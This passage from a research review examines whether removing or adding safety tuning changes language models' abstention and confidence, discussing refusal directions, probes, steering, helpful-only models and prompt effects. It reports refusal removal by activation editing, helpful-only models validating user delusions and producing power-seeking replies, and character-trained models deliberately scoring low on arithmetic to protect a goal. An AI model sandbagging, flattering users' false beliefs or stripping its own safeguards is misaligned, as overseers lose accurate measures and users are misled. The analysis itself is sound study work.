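An earlier pilot was also flawed, because its two models had been compressed with different software. Its results suggested that removing refusals also removed doubt and eliminated low-confidence forecasts. With uncompressed models, removing refusals made Gemma's low-confidence forecasts more common.

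Both errors are easy to make with models from community publishers, and either could be mistaken for an effect of removing refusals. Huang, Li and colleagues had already shown how much the chat format alone can change measured confidence, so even a small formatting difference is a reason for suspicion. Checking the rendered prompts is a sensible first step in such comparisons.

### Small losses on TruthfulQA

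Models with refusal removed also tend to score a few points lower on *TruthfulQA*, a standard test of factual answers. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, suppressed refusals in 13 open chat models. All 13 then scored lower on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. Their scores on five other benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, mostly within noise. One exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K.

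Later work found the same weakness in newer models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families lost between 3.0 and 8.3 points. A more precise edit that suppressed refusals about as well reduced the losses by about 40% on average. A good part of the damage therefore comes from the edit's imprecision rather than the absence of refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heavier refusal removal worsened TruthfulQA results by up to 21.8% but did not significantly change GSM8K results.

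Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that safety tuning covers. Their example is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B answered that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The version with refusal removed acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Removing refusal made the model more likely to go along with the question, probably without removing any of its knowledge about UFOs.

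A single example can't explain the average loss, and the scores don't reveal whether the models lost knowledge or became more willing to assert things. The reason lies in how TruthfulQA is scored. In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write an answer. The researcher calculates how likely the model finds each of the listed true and false answers, and the score is the true answers' share:

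$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a)}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability the model gives to answer *a*. The score compares only the listed answers, as in Huang, Lu and colleagues' exam tests, so any chance that the model would decline cancels out, and removing it doesn't change the score.

Arditi and colleagues used the settings of a public leaderboard that scored this multiple-choice version. Greater willingness to answer can't by itself explain the edited models' lower scores, because those models must also have shifted some probability from true answers to false ones. This could happen if the edits removed knowledge, or if they made the models favour popular false claims more strongly without removing the knowledge that those claims are false.

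In the free-response version, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" both count as true. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they score informativeness separately. A refusal-removed model could lose truthfulness points by guessing where it used to abstain, even with its knowledge intact, or by forgetting what it knew. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to report how many answers were true, false and non-committal before and after the edit.

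### Better reports of planted concepts

Refusal removal can also make a model more willing to give a correct answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to Gemma 3 27B while it was running. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In other trials, they added nothing.

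| Gemma 3 27B | Original | Refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a planted concept | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected it and named it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Claimed to detect one when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Suppressing refusals had similar effects in four other models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they answer "no" even when they have detected something. Detection also rose substantially when the researchers trained the unedited models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed internal states, which supports this explanation.

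The edited model said "yes" far more often than the original, and it was right about the concept in 38% of its detections, down from 43%. This looks a good deal like a lower answering threshold, since one would expect a less cautious model to attempt more answers with slightly lower accuracy.

The rise could also mean that the edited model had become better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. Signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate the two explanations. It assumes that each trial produces an internal signal that varies along a bell curve, with a higher average when a concept is present. The model says "yes" when the signal passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

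$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A change of threshold alone leaves *d′* where it was.

The edited model's *d′* is about 1.8. The original model's *d′* depends heavily on its exact false-alarm rate, which was measured at 0.0% but could be slightly higher. If the true rate was 0.12%, or about one false alarm in 850 trials, *d′* was also 1.8 and the edit changed only the threshold. If it was 1%, *d′* was about 1.1 and the edit also improved discrimination. Ruling out a rate of 0.12% would take several thousand trials without a false alarm, so the edit may have changed only the threshold.

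The original model had more information about its activations than its answers revealed. The researchers also trained a small adjustment to the model that did not change its refusals. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the adjustment raised detection by 75 points without adding false alarms.

Of the results on refusal-removed models, this one is the most suggestive about willingness to answer under uncertainty, but it may not apply to ordinary questions. Chat models commonly learn to say that they have no inner life, so the edit could weaken that specific denial. They are not similarly taught to deny knowing ordinary facts, such as football results. The edit also did some damage to the model, which became incoherent when the researchers planted concepts more strongly, so they had to compare the versions at a lower strength than in most of their experiments.

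### Models trained to comply

Developers train helpful-only models to comply, which avoids the problem of blunt edits. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined how such models behave outside harmful requests. They tested helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B; and a version of Qwen3.5 with refusals removed.

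The finding most relevant to guessing is that Jinx, the refusal-removed Qwen and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 supported delusional beliefs that users expressed. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model trained never to refuse may also learn never to question what the user says. If so, it might abstain less on questions with a false premise, where abstaining means telling the user that the premise is wrong. The refusal-removed Llama's answer about UFOs fits this pattern. Never questioning the user wouldn't make a model guess more on plain trivia, where the user has asserted nothing.

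Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Training them to comply had apparently made the behavior hard to reverse with a prompt. An instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure is different, and a helpful-only model might follow it well.

Khursheed and colleagues didn't know how most of these models had been trained, so they trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus math problems to preserve general ability. The new models had many of the same faults. They went along with users too readily, resisted the system prompt asking for refusals, and often expressed regret about a harmful answer when asked about it. Some gave harmful or power-seeking replies to unrelated questions, a side effect researchers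 call *emergent misalignment*.

Khursheed and colleagues also ran the control that Son and colleagues' experiment with added safety examples lacked. They repeated the supervised stage using the same amount of harmless data instead of the compliance data. The resulting models seldom complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause these two problems in the models trained on compliance data. This makes it more plausible that the compliance data caused the other faults too, but the control is direct evidence only about these two.

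Many of the faults were avoidable. Khursheed and colleagues wrote a description of a well-behaved helpful-only assistant and trained models on questions about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on the description. These character-trained models showed less misalignment and less regret than models trained only to comply, and they were better at refusing when a system prompt asked them to. But they still often validated users' delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent this.

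Character training also made models' knowledge harder to measure. The models trained on synthetic documents sometimes did badly on simple arithmetic on purpose when they had read that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been given. A low factual score from such a model might therefore underestimate its knowledge.

### A reward for answering every question

Comparing a helpful-only model with its released counterpart may not isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the helpful-only model may also have been trained to answer everything. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model "to answer every query".

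Filtering the data removes safety tuning, but a reward for answering every query also teaches new behavior. The reward was presumably meant to discourage refusals of harmful requests. But "I don't know" also fails to answer the query, so it earns less than a guess unless the reward model makes an exception for honest uncertainty. A model trained this way could learn to guess at football results because of the reward rather than the loss of its safety tuning.

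If the released version of the perfectly calibrated model declines the 30 hardest of the 100 questions and the helpful-only version answers them all, safety tuning has not necessarily raised the answering threshold. The released version might have declined the same 30 without safety tuning, because its developer had also trained it to admit uncertainty. In that case, the reward for answering would account for the whole difference.

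The filter could have a similar effect. If it removes every reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that", it may also remove some honest abstentions. The helpful-only model would then be trained on fewer examples of admitting ignorance than the released one was. The size of the effect depends on what the filter removed, and OpenAI mentions only safety-relevant queries and refusals.

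The label "helpful-only" also doesn't guarantee that a model never refuses. Wang and colleagues note that their helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, still refused in some domains. Khursheed and colleagues found that the helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests. They also found that some pretrained models often refused harmful requests after training only on harmless math conversations. Leaving out safety data doesn't always prevent refusals, as the Allen Institute's version of Tülu 3 without safety data had already suggested.

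Most of these confounds, such as rewarding every answer and filtering out abstentions, should make a model answer more often if they have any effect, and so should removing safety tuning. A higher answer rate in a helpful-only model would therefore be hard to interpret, but an unchanged rate would be good evidence that safety tuning had not been preventing many answers.

The released GPT-4o attempted nearly every SimpleQA question, so its helpful-only version could hardly have answered more. Testing a model that often declines, such as GPT-5-mini, would be far more informative. A developer with a helpful-only version of such a model could run it and the released version on the same questions, then publish how many each declined and how many each answered correctly.

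## Whether safety refusals and 'I don't know' share a mechanism

Counting answers can show whether safety tuning made a model abstain more often, but not how training on harmful requests would have that effect. The model may use the same internal signal to decline a request for a bomb recipe and an obscure football question. Safety tuning that strengthened this signal would then produce more "I don't know" replies, even if no training example involved uncertainty. If the model uses separate signals, the extra abstention would need another explanation, such as the cautious style of the training answers.

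Several teams have looked inside open models for a signal shared by safety refusals and "I don't know" answers. Most found that changing one behavior can change the other, but their estimates of how similar the two underlying signals are range from almost unrelated to largely the same. None measured how safety tuning affects these signals on ordinary trivia questions.

### Directions, probes and steering

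As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network updates a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and Llama-3-8B has 4,096 of them per token at each layer. A *direction* is a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. When the activations move far enough along the refusal direction, the model usually refuses.

Researchers usually estimate a direction by subtracting averages. They run the model on prompts it should decline and prompts it should answer, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and compute

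$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{decline}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answer}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average over one set of prompts. Accidental differences between prompts mostly cancel out, but systematic ones don't, even if they have nothing to do with declining. If the harmful prompts are all commands and the harmless ones are all questions, *r* will partly encode the difference between commands and questions. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction with this method, using harmful and harmless instructions from two separate datasets.

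To compare two directions *a* and *b*, researchers use *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and two random directions of that length are almost always close to right angles. In Qwen3-4B, a random direction typically had a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.19 is therefore far above chance, but the two directions are still 79 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

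A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe trained on safety refusals also picks out knowledge refusals, the two have a pattern in common. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, while the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

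*Steering* tests cause and effect. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction from the model's activations while it is writing, and checks whether the replies change. Its weakness is that a large multiple can put the model in a state no real prompt would produce. Models steered this strongly often repeat themselves or write nonsense.

### Matched sets of four prompts

Son and colleagues designed their prompts to keep irrelevant differences out of the comparison. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number. The model should decline when the number belongs to a character in an invented novel, because the number doesn't exist, or to a named person in the user's apartment building, because the number is private. The two control prompts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

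They tested the three original models and a version of each that they had tuned first for knowledge and then for safety. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models declined the two that called for refusal and answered the two controls, which left 213 sets. For each model, they subtracted the average for the controls from the average for the declined prompts, which gave one direction for knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The values were slightly higher in the original models than in the tuned ones, so the added tuning did not create the overlap.

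The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine *c*, because the projection of either direction onto their midpoint is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.92 when *c* is 0.70 and 0.95 when *c* is 0.79. Even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71.

A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, about as well as it did on safety prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was 95% to 96% accurate on knowledge prompts but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. It may have learned to detect a feature specific to the knowledge prompts, such as an invented name.

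This asymmetry matters for safety tuning because the pattern that marks a safety refusal is also present when the model declines for lack of knowledge, so strengthening that pattern could plausibly affect both. However, a probe's accuracy depends on its cutoff as well as its direction. The knowledge probe might rank the safety prompts fairly well and still misclassify many of them because its cutoff is in the wrong place. AUROC, which ignores the cutoff, would have settled this, but the paper reports only accuracy for the transfer tests.

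Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies a reason. They translated the directions into the words each makes more likely. The common direction favors words like "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy", and it emerges mainly in the last few layers. The method itself produces some of this late split, because it defines the knowledge-specific direction as what remains at the final layer after removing the common part. The finding that the two types of refusal stay similar until then is more informative, and it held when the researchers used other reference layers. But the probes' asymmetry was present from the early layers, so the model seems to have some information about the type of refusal well before it states a reason.

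The prompts are a bigger concern because the instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both the knowledge and the safety side. Both subtractions may therefore capture a shift from an obscure or private target to a public institution, which would make the two directions look alike even if the refusals had nothing in common. The knowledge prompts also come from the same sensitive topics as the safety prompts, including stalking, malware and forged documents. A model might decline a question about a made-up document partly because it sounds like a request for a forgery, and the filtering checked only that the models declined, not why they did.

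A second set of prompts, based on XSTest, gave a similar cosine of 0.76 in one newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. This is some reassurance, but the best test would use knowledge prompts on topics unrelated to safety.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues did use ordinary questions. They compared three reasons to decline, testing each with pairs of prompts that share a template. An ambiguous question asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and its clear partner specifies the 2006 film. A question beyond the model's knowledge asks who wrote an invented novel, and its partner asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A harmful request asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and its partner asks for one on planning meals.

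They computed a direction for each reason for declining from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The model declined more when they added a direction and less when they subtracted it. Directions computed from unmatched datasets had consistently smaller effects, which supports the idea that unmatched prompts mix irrelevant features into a direction and weaken its effect.

Changing the harm or missing-knowledge direction also changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons. Changing the ambiguity direction affected refusals due to missing knowledge but not those due to harm. In one example, the model was asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unsteered model said it didn't recall the character. With the harm direction weakened, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

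In this example, changing a safety signal altered the answer to a harmless question, which is close to the effect that safety tuning would need to have. Yet the cosine between the harm and missing-knowledge directions was only 0.19, measured at the layers where each worked best. The cosine was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm.

The experiment covered two small models, with 3 and 4 billion weights. Its judge recorded whether the models declined to answer, but not whether their answers were correct. The questions about invented novels and characters also tested only one kind of ignorance, because a model that detects unfamiliar names can still fail to detect errors in what it has learned about a real football match.

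### From abstention to safety

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed one direction each for questions whose answer is missing from the supplied text, unsolvable math problems, and questions with a false premise. They then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits all three. In three models, this shared direction captured 55% to 67% of the three original directions' combined squared length. Three unrelated directions would have given about a third.

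When Lim and colleagues added this shared abstention direction, which was computed without TriviaQA, the models abstained on 88% to 93% of the TriviaQA questions they had previously attempted. Adding a random direction of the same size made them abstain on at most 13%. Adding the shared direction this strongly stops the models from answering almost everything, whether or not they know the answer.

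The direction may not be specific to uncertainty either. Steering raised abstention from 8–14% to 64–90% on short conversational openers, where there is nothing to be uncertain about. The steered Llama responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent withholding a response in general.

The abstention direction was distinct from a safety-refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts, but the two overlapped, with cosine similarity ranging from 0.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.68 in Gemma 3 12B. Weakening the abstention direction made all three models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a random change of the same size had little effect. Removing the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with safety refusal clearly reduced this effect in two of the models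 but hardly at all in Llama. The effect persisted to some degree in every model, so the measured overlap can't fully explain it.

Lim and colleagues also tested the safety direction on trivia questions, including one about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention direction added, Llama replied that there was no record of such a person. With the safety direction added, Llama replied that it couldn't provide information on that, and Gemma replied that it couldn't answer because the reply would be sexually suggestive. Across 100 TriviaQA questions per model, at least 96% of the valid replies under the safety direction used safety language. Under the abstention direction, 87% to 96% cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise.

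If safety tuning makes models decline trivia questions by strengthening the safety direction, the extra refusals should read like policy refusals. If most of them are "I don't know" replies, the tuning has probably changed something else. Reading the trivia replies from Son and colleagues' safety-tuned models would be an easy way to test this.

### One model, three measurements

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, found that safety refusals and abstention had much less in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the safety direction and the abstention direction averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance.

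This is the most direct test of whether abstention depends on the safety direction, and the result was negative. The result also suggests that a model with refusals removed from its weights should say "I don't know" about as often as the original, because editing the weights this way has much the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs.

Differences between models can't account for the disagreement, since several of the studies tested the same ones.

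| Model | Son and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Aaliyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.68 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.25 | 0.18 at most |

For Gemma 2 9B, the three studies found angles of about 45, 73 and 83 degrees between the directions. The studies used different methods to choose layers, and Son and colleagues report the result from the layer with the highest value. The choice of layer can't explain the gap for the Llama models, because Aaliyan's highest value at any layer was only 0.18. Differences in the prompts are the most likely cause.

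Matching each declined prompt with a similar answered one isn't enough to produce a high cosine. Itai and colleagues matched their pairs this way and got 0.19. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, matched possible math and code problems with similar impossible ones, such as computing the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, the direction that separated possible from impossible problems had an average cosine of 0.087 with the safety refusal direction.

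Son and colleagues matched the knowledge prompts with the safety prompts, using the same topics and templates for both. This could raise the cosine between the two directions by removing differences in topic that hide a shared refusal signal. It could also raise the cosine misleadingly, by adding the same irrelevant component to both directions, such as the shift to public institutions.

Du and Hu's results show how large the irrelevant part of the overlap can be. They got their figure of 0.087 after filtering the main features of the answerable prompts out of the activations. Without the filter, the average cosine was 0.24, and about 81% of it came from those features, which Du and Hu interpret as topic, format and sentence structure. The unfiltered cosine reached 0.78 in one case, as high as nearly all of Son and colleagues' values, but no filtered cosine was above 0.16. The filter may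 also have removed some real refusal signal, so the true overlap could lie between the filtered and unfiltered values. Applying the filter to Son and colleagues' prompts would show how much of the overlap they found remains.

The conflict between Aaliyan and Itai and colleagues may have a simpler explanation. Removing a direction sets its strength to zero, while subtracting a fixed amount can push it well below zero. If an ordinary trivia question activates the safety direction only weakly, removing that direction would change little, but a strong subtraction could push the model toward complying with every request, including questions about people who don't exist. If this is right, abstention doesn't normally depend on the safety direction, but a large enough change in that direction can affect it.

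### How separate signals can have a common effect

Directions can be nearly at right angles and still affect the same behavior. Suppose one signal in a middle layer marks a request as dangerous, another marks a name as unfamiliar, and a component in a later layer begins an apology when either is strong. Even if the cosine between the two signals is zero, strengthening either one makes the model decline. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* makes the general point that two directions at right angles don't necessarily act independently when researchers intervene on them.

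In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, needless refusals and responses to incomplete or unsupported requests. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. This supports a shared mechanism for declining, but the categories don't include plain lack of knowledge, so the result doesn't show that "I don't know" is part of that mechanism.

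The shared mechanism could also be a default tendency to decline. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Itai and colleagues summarize, describes a circuit that represents "can't answer" and is on by default. Features that respond to familiar names switch it off, and the model then answers. When these features switch it off by mistake, the model makes something up. The researchers could induce both refusals and made-up answers by intervening on the circuit.

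If other models work this way, the effect of safety tuning on trivia would depend on which part of the circuit it changed. If tuning strengthened the default, it would mainly affect questions about half-familiar names, because very familiar names would still switch the default off. This would look like a higher answering threshold, as Qwen showed after safety examples were added. If tuning instead added a push toward declining after the familiarity check, it would stop answers about familiar and unfamiliar names alike, as seems to have happened with Gemma. No one has looked for either change in a safety-tuned model.

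Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for overlap in the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, instead of in its directions. They switched off one head at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. A head counted as promoting hallucination if switching it off lowered the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. Likewise, a head counted as promoting refusal if switching it off lowered the probability of a refusal more than that of a harmful reply.

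Many heads appeared on both lists. Steering the model toward truthful answers also weakened its safety refusals, slightly when the steering was mild and severely when it was strong. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the heads that appeared on both lists.

But the same head can carry separate signals for the two behaviors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They used it to identify features specific to refusal in the overlapping heads, then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while keeping the updates from changing those features. The model became much better at the task and stayed about as safe as the original, which suggests that training can change one set of features without disturbing the other.

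The word "hallucination" also makes the study sound more relevant to abstention than it is. The study measured whether the model preferred true answers to false ones on TruthfulQA, not whether it said "I don't know". TruthfulQA also includes sensitive topics, which could explain some of the overlap with refusal.

### From steering to training

Lim and colleagues report the strongest causal result, that weakening abstention also weakens safety refusals. This doesn't guarantee the reverse, that changing safety behavior through tuning would affect abstention. The evidence for that reverse effect is mixed. Itai and colleagues changed the harm direction and altered how their model handled invented names, and Son and colleagues' safety probe also detected knowledge refusals. But when Aaliyan removed the safety direction, abstention stayed the same.

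Even a clear steering effect wouldn't show that safety tuning changes a model's willingness to answer when uncertain. Steering applies the same change to every prompt, harmful or harmless. Safety tuning usually includes harmless requests that the model should answer, so the model can learn to produce a strong refusal signal on harmful prompts without changing the signal on others. If refusals and "I don't know" share a mechanism, safety tuning could affect both, but whether it does depends on how much it changes the signal on harmless questions, which no study has measured.

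Son and colleagues had versions of all three models tuned only on safety examples, but left them out of their activation analysis, which used the original models and the versions tuned for both knowledge and safety. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether the extra declining on trivia after safety tuning came through the shared direction.

The cosine between the safety and knowledge directions also doesn't measure how much safety tuning changes the model's replies. Suppose safety tuning pushes the activations for a trivia question 10 units along the safety direction. This moves them 7.5 units along the knowledge direction if the cosine is 0.75, and 1.9 units if it is 0.19. Whether either shift changes the reply depends on how close the model already was to declining. A small shift could change many replies if the model was close to declining on many questions, while a large one could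 change none if it was far from declining on all of them.

Du and Hu provide the only evidence here on how real post-training affects the relationship, from comparing six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on impossible math problems. If post-training linked recognizing an impossible problem to safety refusal, the cosine between the directions for the two should have risen substantially. It rose by 0.037 on average and by 0.110 at most. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama pair with shared pretraining, it was unchanged to three decimal places, though the base model refused too rarely for Du and Hu to verify its safety direction properly.

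This makes it less likely that post-training merges the two signals, at least for impossible math. Spillover is still possible, because training can make a model more likely to decline everything without changing the angle between the directions.

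## What prompts do to the same behaviour

Adding one line to a prompt can change how often a model answers by more than Son and colleagues' extra safety examples did. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it went from declining most SimpleQA questions to declining almost none. Most of these shifts look like a change in how confident the model must be before it answers, because a model that answers less often also gets a larger share of its answers right. But it is hard to set this threshold to a chosen level with a prompt. Training a model to abstain can have much the same effect as a prompt, so the two are easy to confuse.

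### An "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem lists facts and a conclusion, and the model must use the facts to decide whether the conclusion is "true" or "false". Half the problems came from FLD, a computer-generated set, and half from FOLIO, which uses more natural language. The researchers then ran the same problems with "Unknown" as a third choice, although every problem had a definite answer. The figures below are from the paper's 2026 revision, except the last column, which is calculated from the others.

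| Model and test | Right without the option | Right with it | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy when answering, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
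| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Ling and colleagues treat this as a fault and call it abstention inflation.

The models abstained selectively, though. Without the "Unknown" option, they got 79% of the problems right and 21% wrong. With it, they got 59% right and 6% wrong, so their accuracy when answering rose from 79% to 91%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score per 100 problems falls from 59 to about 54. If a wrong answer loses three points, the score rises from 17 to 42. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of undetermined problems, so they could tell determined and undetermined problems apart fairly well.

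To find out whether the models could have solved the problems they gave up on, Ling and colleagues asked again without the option. About 66% of the new answers were right, but a guess between two choices is right half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest. The share it gets right is then

$$P = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = 2P - 1$$

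With *P* at 66%, α is 32%. By this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems they had abandoned. The follow-up message also told the model that the answer could be worked out and to avoid mistakes, a hint the original prompt didn't contain. GPT-5.4-nano, which abstained the most on FLD, got only 52.5% of its abandoned FLD problems right when pressed, barely better than guessing.

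Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention, whatever the word means. However, the instructions still listed *undetermined* as a possible verdict, along with true and false, so a model could easily work out what "Cerulean" stood for. The experiment shows that the label hardly matters, but testing whether an extra option is enough would require a prompt that doesn't mention "undetermined".

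The same detail may explain why four-option exam questions gave such a different result. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any test. The instructions for those questions didn't cover undetermined answers. "Unknown" is also a less natural answer to a medical exam question than to a logic problem.

The exact figures may not hold for the public versions of these models. According to a late note in the paper, the commercial models ran on a partner company's own servers and performed very differently there from the public versions.

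### Does training create the sensitivity?

If training on abstentions makes a model overuse "Unknown", the effect should be weaker in a base model. Ling and colleagues tested this inside OLMo 3 7B with a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities as though that layer were the last. At each layer they computed

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unknown})}{P(\text{proved}) + P(\text{disproved})}$$

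and measured how far it rose when the prompt listed "unknown" as a permitted answer. Nearly all of the rise came in the last eight of the 33 layers they measured. Averaged over those eight, it was 13.9 for the version after supervised fine-tuning, 4.7 for the base model and 0.6 for a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

This points to supervised fine-tuning, but the measure favours models that follow instructions well. Such a model gives "unknown" almost no probability when the prompt doesn't allow it, so that probability has much further to rise when the prompt does. At the last layer, the fine-tuned version's rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds of "unknown" by more than 100,000, but if those odds started at one in a billion, they would still be tiny after the rise. Ling and colleagues generated no answers in this test, so it doesn't show how often each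 version would have abstained.

They also argue that the model works out the right answer and the last layers then override it. The evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge that they did not read "true" or "false" from the middle layers. A separate classifier, applied to the written reasoning behind the commercial models' abstentions, found the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases but the opposite one in 37.4%.

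The comparison of Gemma 4 models is easier to interpret because it counts actual answers. Ling and colleagues ran base and instruction-tuned versions at four sizes. At the two smallest sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, the gap in abstention between base and tuned models nearly closed, partly because larger tuned models abstained less than smaller ones and partly because larger base models abstained more.

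Post-training therefore seems to create the sensitivity in small models, while large base models already have much of it. Safety tuning needn't be involved in either case. Instruction tuning teaches a model to use the answer choices it gets, and that alone could make it choose "Unknown" more often. Ling and colleagues suggest that human raters may reward abstention as the safe choice even when the model could have answered. Safety tuning could increase abstention this way, but they didn't test it.

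### Asking for 75% confidence

A more direct approach is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the scoring rule in the prompt, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested their wording on open models. An abstention scores *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*, as under the penalty rule. Moon tested four small models at three stages (after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release), making 12 versions in all, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

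A model that follows the rule should abstain more as the target rises. The table gives the share of questions on which models abstained.

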